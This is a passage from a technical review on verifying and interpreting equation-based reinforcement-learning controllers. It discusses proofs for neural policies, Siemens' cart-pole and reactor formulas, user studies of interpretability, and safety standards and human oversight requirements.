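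### What verifiers can do with neural controllers

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides proofs about neural policies into two groups. Step-wise proofs concern a single decision. For example, they can show that for every sensor reading in a given range, the network never chooses "forward" when there is an obstacle ahead. Multi-step proofs follow the network and the system together over time, as in the reachability examples above.

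Step-wise tools are the more mature kind. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the best of five tools settled all 50 questions in a benchmark on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, proving 34 properties and refuting 16, and the weakest settled 19. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-hard, however, and can be slow. Marzari and colleagues report that exactly mapping the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision took 6,352 seconds for one aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method mapped 91% of that region in 13 seconds without including any safe inputs.

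A step-wise proof does not rule out an accident. A car can make an acceptable decision at every moment and still arrive at a bend too fast to brake. Multi-step proofs cover this, but only at a much smaller scale. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), reachability analysis works for networks with hundreds of neurons, but the calculated sets become far too large as networks grow. Cyranka and colleagues' deep network had 700 neurons for a system with two moving parts.

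Barrier certificates avoid the step-by-step calculation. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is zero or less for all starting states and positive for all unsafe ones. If no step can take it from zero or less to a positive value, the system can never become unsafe. In the toy example with the tree, |x| − 1 is such a function. Lyapunov functions are used similarly to prove stability. They measure a kind of distance from the target that never increases. For the linearised cart-pole with k = 10, a quadratic Lyapunov function must exist, because the Routh–Hurwitz test has shown that the loop is stable. In harder problems, researchers train a second network as the certificate and must then verify that network too.

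A large policy does not always need its own proof. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* puts a small verified network underneath a planner with millions of neurons. The planner proposes a path, and the small network keeps the vehicle close to it. The turbines that Hein and colleagues had in mind have a similar arrangement, with dedicated low-level controllers that guarantee safety. If the guarantee holds whatever the upper layer does, it matters less whether that layer is an equation or a network.

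### Are short formulas easier to verify?

Cyranka and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they applied the same interval arithmetic to every controller. They could enclose bad cart-pole trajectories of 2,000 steps for the formulas and the 25-neuron network, but not for the deep network, because the intervals became too wide. The formulas therefore probably benefited from their small size rather than their algebraic form. Enclosing one pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps for a formula still required numbers with 163 binary digits, about three times the usual precision.

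In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers made of logic-gate networks. These controllers divide the state space into many small boxes and give each box one fixed action, as a decision tree does. The repair program tracks the reachable sets. When it finds a possible accident, it searches for an earlier box where a different action would avoid the accident, and changes only that box's action.

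One task was to keep a car from hitting the slower car in front. The table shows the average combined time for verification and repair when every method was given in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Controller | Repair method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | Changing single boxes | 2 seconds |
| Logic gates | Retraining on failures | 25 seconds |
| ReLU network | Retraining on failures | 1,760 seconds |

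All three ended with a proof of safety. The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The logic gates were about 70 times faster there, although the two rows also used different verification programs. When the hopeless states were not known in advance, the new method took 19 seconds, and its proofs still covered unlimited time.

A circuit of logic gates is hard to read but easy to verify because, as with a tree, the verifier never has to calculate how the action varies within a box. An equation policy's action changes continuously with the state, so the verifier has to bound the formula over each box, as it would for a network.

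A short formula has few operations in which error can build up, and it can often be simplified together with the equations of motion, as with 1.1x − 0.6x. Some short formulas are still hard to verify. The controller for the physical cart-pole by Hein and colleagues contains the quotient discussed earlier, whose denominator can reach zero. If a box includes a point where this happens, the verifier has to allow for any force the motor can produce. Policies that use past measurements are also harder to verify, because the state must include those measurements. A box for the cart-pole has four dimensions, while one for the industrial benchmark's full window would have 180.

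Kresse and colleagues also show how difficult it can be to interpret a failed proof. On a simulated car, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. The program removed this possibility in 42 seconds by changing 39 boxes. It is unclear whether the accident could really have happened or whether the calculated sets were too large. All their systems have few dimensions, and they call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge.

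### A proof needs a model of the system

König and colleagues used the exact equations of CartPole and the mountain car, and most methods in the survey by Marzari and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. An operator with only a recorded batch of data has neither the exact equations nor an accurate approximation. The pendulum results show how much this can matter. Changing only the order in which the simulator updates two numbers caused some well-behaved formulas to spin the pendulum forever.

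One could verify an equation policy on the learned world model, but the verifier would then have to handle neural networks at every step, even though the policy is a formula. For the cart-pole, Hein and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of ten neurons, or about 120 neurons for the four state variables, which is within the range of current tools. For a larger plant, the world model could easily be too big to verify, and writing the policy as an equation would not help.

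Extending such a proof from the world model to the real system requires a limit on the model's error. In the toy example with the tree, suppose the true next value of x can differ from the prediction by up to 0.1. The reachable interval then grows from between −0.9 and 0.9 to between −1 and 1. This is still within the starting interval, so the proof still holds, but it would fail if the error could reach 0.11.

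A proof requires a limit on the error that holds everywhere in the reachable set, and a recorded batch alone cannot supply one. Where the batch has no records, the limit has to come from new measurements or from knowledge of the physics, such as how fast a temperature can rise at full power.

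## Case reports and studies of human readers

The Siemens researchers have also used GPRL on a physical cart-pole and in industrial control software for a simulated chemical reactor. Both resulting policies are short enough to check by hand, so they show what an engineer can learn from reading a formula and what requires other knowledge.

### A cart-pole built from cheap parts

Hein and colleagues built the cart-pole from inexpensive components, including an ultrasonic sensor and an angle sensor. The readings were noisy, and the program had to estimate velocities from successive positions. To compensate, they let the policy use the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and velocity, and the action at each of the last ten time steps, 50 numbers in all.

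From a world model fitted to the 17,000 or so transitions that a person recorded with a game pad, GPRL evolved the following policy:

action = 25 × θ₀ − θ₉ / (0.65 + ω₈) + ρ₇ + v₁

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, ρ the cart's position and v the cart's velocity. Subscripts show how many steps ago a value was recorded. The complexity score is 14 by the Siemens weights.

Hein and colleagues report that this formula came from the first attempt and balanced the pole. They link to a video but give no score, number of falls or balancing time. Siemens' *Cartpole@CeBIT2018*, the description of a video from a 2018 trade fair, lists an evolved policy and two neural methods, all trained on the same ten-minute batch of driving data. It is a rare case of equations and networks trained on the same recordings of a real machine, but the description gives no scores either.

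Most of the formula is easy to follow. The first term pushes the cart towards the side the pole is leaning to. When the pole is barely moving, the quotient is about 1.5 times the old angle θ₉, which is small next to 25 times the current angle. But the quotient grows quickly as ω₈ approaches −0.65. The old angle is multiplied by 25 at −0.61 and by 100 at −0.64. At −0.66 it is multiplied by −100, so the term pushes just as hard in the opposite direction.

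Whether the pole ever moves at that speed depends on the units. The world model adds the angular velocity directly to the angle, so ω is the change in angle per time step. The trade-fair demonstrator made a decision every 20 milliseconds. If the physical cart-pole in the 2020 paper did the same and measured angles in radians, −0.65 would mean more than five full turns per second, which should not happen while the pole is balancing. If the angles were in degrees, it would mean about 33 degrees per second, an ordinary speed for a pole that has started to fall. Hein and colleagues do not state the unit, so a reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether this fault matters.

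The effect of a huge value also depends on whether anything limits the output. A motor has a maximum force, so a huge value would probably become a full-strength push for a step or two, possibly in the wrong direction. The cart might recover in the middle of the track but not near the end. If the denominator is exactly zero, the program could also stop with an error. Hein and colleagues do not describe a safeguard for either case.

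An engineer could set a minimum size for the denominator, or delete the quotient and score the shorter formula on the world model. Either change takes minutes but would create a new policy, which would need its own tests on the machine.

### A temperature rule for a reactor

Hein and Labisch worked with a simulated reactor that turns monomer into polymer. The reaction gives off heat, and a surrounding jacket heats or cools the tank. Normally, the operator chooses a target temperature and a PID controller steers the temperature towards it. Hein and Labisch kept this controller "for safety and acceptance reasons" and used GPRL to learn a rule that adjusts the target temperature it receives.

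They recorded 100 simulated production runs. In each, they changed the setpoint once, at a random time, to a value between 352 and 365 kelvin. They trained the world model on these recordings. In kelvin, the formula that they chose with process experts is:

setpoint = T₃₀ − 2 × (T − S) − 6.47

T is the current temperature, T₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds ago and S the operator's target. The −1 in the normalised version becomes −6.47 because one normalised unit is 6.47 kelvin.

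When the reactor has been exactly on target for 30 seconds, the formula gives a setpoint about 6.5 kelvin below the target. The control code also keeps the setpoint between 352 and 365 kelvin. The table shows the effect of this offset and these limits at the four targets that Hein and Labisch tested, along with the reduction in control deviation compared with a constant setpoint of S.

| Target (K) | Formula's output when on target (K) | Setpoint after limits (K) | Reduction in control deviation |
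|---|---|---|---|
| 352 | 345.5 | 352 | 0.3% |
| 358 | 351.5 | 352 | 33.5% |
| 362 | 355.5 | 355.5 | 37.7% |
| 365 | 358.5 | 358.5 | 30.1% |

The rule made almost no difference at 352 kelvin because, after the initial heating, the lower limit raises the setpoint to 352, the same value the PID controller would have received without the rule.

Anyone who can do the algebra will notice the 6.5 kelvin, but only someone who knows the plant can judge whether it is a mistake. With a constant setpoint of 358 kelvin, the reactor overshot its target badly. A lower setpoint makes the PID controller cool harder, which is sensible while the reaction is producing heat.

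But if the PID controller always brought the reactor to the setpoint it received, the temperature would settle where T = T − 2 × (T − S) − 6.47, which is 3.2 kelvin below the target. The rule is accurate only if the reactor stays about 6.5 kelvin warmer than the PID controller's setpoint. That gap depends on the recipe and on how the controller is tuned. If engineers improved the tuning, or switched to a reaction that gives off less heat, the constant 6.47 could make the temperature control worse.

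A fixed setpoint 6.5 kelvin below the target, used once the reactor is warm, might achieve much of the improvement without any learning, but Hein and Labisch did not test one. They did not test a neural policy on the reactor either, so the case doesn't show that an equation is better than a network.

The rule is one line of the control code. For the first 30 seconds, before T₃₀ is available, the code uses the operator's target instead. Hein and Labisch write that experts can fully understand the code and easily adjust it. This seems likely for a formula this short, but they did not test the claim.

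The evaluation ran on the same simulation template that had produced the training data. Hein and Labisch note that a real plant would also need safety logic and a way to switch between manual and automatic control, both of which they left out. The setpoint limits cannot replace that logic because they do not limit the reactor's actual temperature. If the thermometer were stuck at 340 kelvin and the target were 358, the formula would give 369.5, which the code would reduce to 365. A PID controller relying on the same thermometer would keep heating. The original control system would fail in the same way, and either system would need a separate sensor with an automatic shutdown.

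Practical experience may be more extensive than these two cases suggest. In the talk abstract *Interpretable Control for Industrial Systems by Genetic Programming*, Hein says that Siemens has evaluated GPRL on traffic lights and wind turbines, and that experts can discuss the policies and select candidates for use. The abstract includes no data and no information on whether any of these policies went into operation.

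### Does length measure readability?

A person may read a policy to predict its next action, find a fault in it or decide when to override it. These tasks require different abilities, and a complexity score does not measure any of them.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested how well people understand formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas and recruited 334 people through universities, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about calculating a formula's output or recognising its graph, and four were about how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined and whether its values stay bounded. These questions about behaviour also matter for an engineer checking the quotient in the cart-pole policy.

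Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them and fitted a formula to the result, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × special operations − 4.5 × nested special operations

Special operations are those beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines, roots and powers. Adding a weighted variable to a sum lowers the score by 1.8 points, while adding a sine lowers it by 4.1, and by another 4.5 if the sine is directly inside another special operation. The Siemens weights also give functions such as tanh a higher weight than a plus sign, but the weights don't depend on nesting.

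The score does not account for whether a formula can divide by zero. The 13-symbol law for the simulated cart-pole and the policy for the physical one both score 73.5, because each has 13 symbols by this count, including six operations, but only one of them can divide by zero. The fit is also rough, with an average error of 26%, and the random formulas had no physical meaning that could have helped or misled a reader.

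*Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) also found that length only partly explains how hard an expression is to interpret. Participants copied 25 expressions and rated the difficulty of interpreting each one. Expressions of the same length received different ratings. Deep nesting made them harder to interpret, and having a few compact blocks made them easier.

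Other researchers measure readability without involving people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* describes a test of about 40,000 decision trees, linear policies and small neural networks, but no evolved equations. The researchers rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

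Trees ran faster than networks because the program follows only one path through a tree. When judged by size, however, a network could rate as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The ranking therefore depends on what the reader wants to do. The paper also cites earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations, so equations may not be the most readable form.

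These measures are easy to compute and repeatable, but they cannot show whether a reader would notice a wrong sign, since a computer takes just as long to add a term as to subtract it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as its measure and reduces a CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. The paper acknowledges that only controlled user studies can show whether such pruning helps people.

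### People who could see the coefficients

In the largest set of experiments on this question, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the formula.

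People who saw the two-feature formula with its coefficients were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they did report slightly more confidence in the formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

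The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overprices it because every bathroom adds $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected people's ability to correct this mistake.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
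| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the formula | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | Corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The people who could see the cause of the error were often worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. In the first two experiments, people had also just predicted the formula's output, which may have moved their own estimates closer to it.

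The participants were members of the public valuing apartments, and control engineers might do better with a policy for their own plant. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by noticing from the formula's coefficients how much it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. An engineer who reviews a policy before installation has time to look for weaknesses, as the researchers did. An operator who has to decide during a shift whether to trust the next action is more like the participants. A readable formula may therefore help much more with review than with supervision.

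### Studies of reinforcement-learning policies

In two recent studies, participants received a readable policy in the form of a decision tree, along with four states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap*, whose authors include Qian and Zhao, reports on 50 people.

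In one of the *ReShap* questions, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. These are below the 2025 tree's thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, which leads to action 7. A participant can answer correctly just by comparing the numbers, without knowing anything about the game. The features have no clear meaning, since a neural network calculates them from the screen. A correct answer therefore shows that the participant can follow the tree, but not that they can judge whether action 7 is a good move.

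The questions also don't fit the tree printed in *ReShap*, which starts with feature 13 and has much smaller thresholds. They fit the older tree from 2025, so the 50 participants probably used that one. *ReShap* presents the answers only as charts, without an overall accuracy, and its study had no comparison group given an equation or a network. The two studies are best treated as one small piece of evidence about trees.

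In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of the policy's decision and asked which goal the policy was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

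| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the policy did in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the policy expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Recognising that a policy's goal is to lose is similar to finding a fault. With the video, people identified this goal in 45 of 100 answers. With the highlighted image, the most common answer was that the goal was to eat dots. People's confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. With the description in words, the more confident answers were less often correct. Asking engineers whether they understand a formula is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

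In the study by Towers and colleagues, the two explanations that covered future behaviour did better than the two about the next action. An equation also describes only the next action, so the reader has to work out where a sequence of actions leads. Showing simulated runs alongside the formula might help, although the study did not test formulas.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for policies that control several cooperating agents. Participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with those of an earlier method. The paper's explanations describe task dependencies and uncertainty, so they too cover more than a single agent's next action.

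### Nobody seems to have tested fault-finding in equations

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, asked people to find a planted fault in an equation policy. The claim that readable equations make faults easier to catch therefore rests on worked examples like the two Siemens cases and on indirect evidence from other kinds of model.

A suitable experiment would give control engineers a fixed amount of time to find faults in several policies, only some of which are faulty. One group would receive equations, and another would receive neural policies that behave almost identically. Both groups should have the same simulator, because engineers can also find faults by running a policy. The faults could include a denominator that reaches zero, a wrong unit and a constant that is right for only one recipe.

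The experiment should also count false alarms, where a reader flags a correct part of the formula as an error. In the 13-symbol cart-pole law, the plus sign in front of the cart's position looks like a mistake but is correct. Because the formula is easy to edit, a reader could "correct" the sign to a minus, which would make the last coefficient in the earlier stability calculation negative and leave the controller unable to balance the pole.

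### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic control systems, requires developers to first identify what could go wrong, then decide how reliable each safety function must be, and document how the design, code and tests achieve this. For a function that operates continuously, the strictest of the standard's four levels allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. That is more than 11,000 years, so successful test runs cannot demonstrate that reliability.

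A related standard for process plants, IEC 61511, covers the safety systems that bring a plant to a safe state when ordinary control fails. The reactor rule would be part of ordinary control. If an independent system shuts the reactor down when it gets too hot, a fault in the rule is more likely to ruin a batch than to cause an accident.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on using AI in safety-related systems. It sorts technology into three classes, which are technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes AI that makes decisions during operation from AI that developers use only while building a system. An evolved equation arguably fits the easiest category in both classifications, because the search ends before the policy runs and leaves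 a fixed line of code that engineers can review like any hand-written control law.

For the reactor, reviewers could check that the code matches the chosen formula, that the conversion to kelvin is correct and that there is no division. They could also calculate the output at the limits of every sensor and see what changes from one version to the next. Being able to make these checks is an advantage over a network with thousands of weights. But the developers still have to supply a list of hazards, evidence of whether the recorded runs included unusually hot batches, and a plan for what should happen when a thermometer fails, because the formula provides none of these.

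The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including certain safety components of machines and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A readable formula can help them understand the limits. For the other tasks, the apartment experiments suggest that operators would benefit more from a warning about unusual conditions and from making their own judgement before they see the policy's output.
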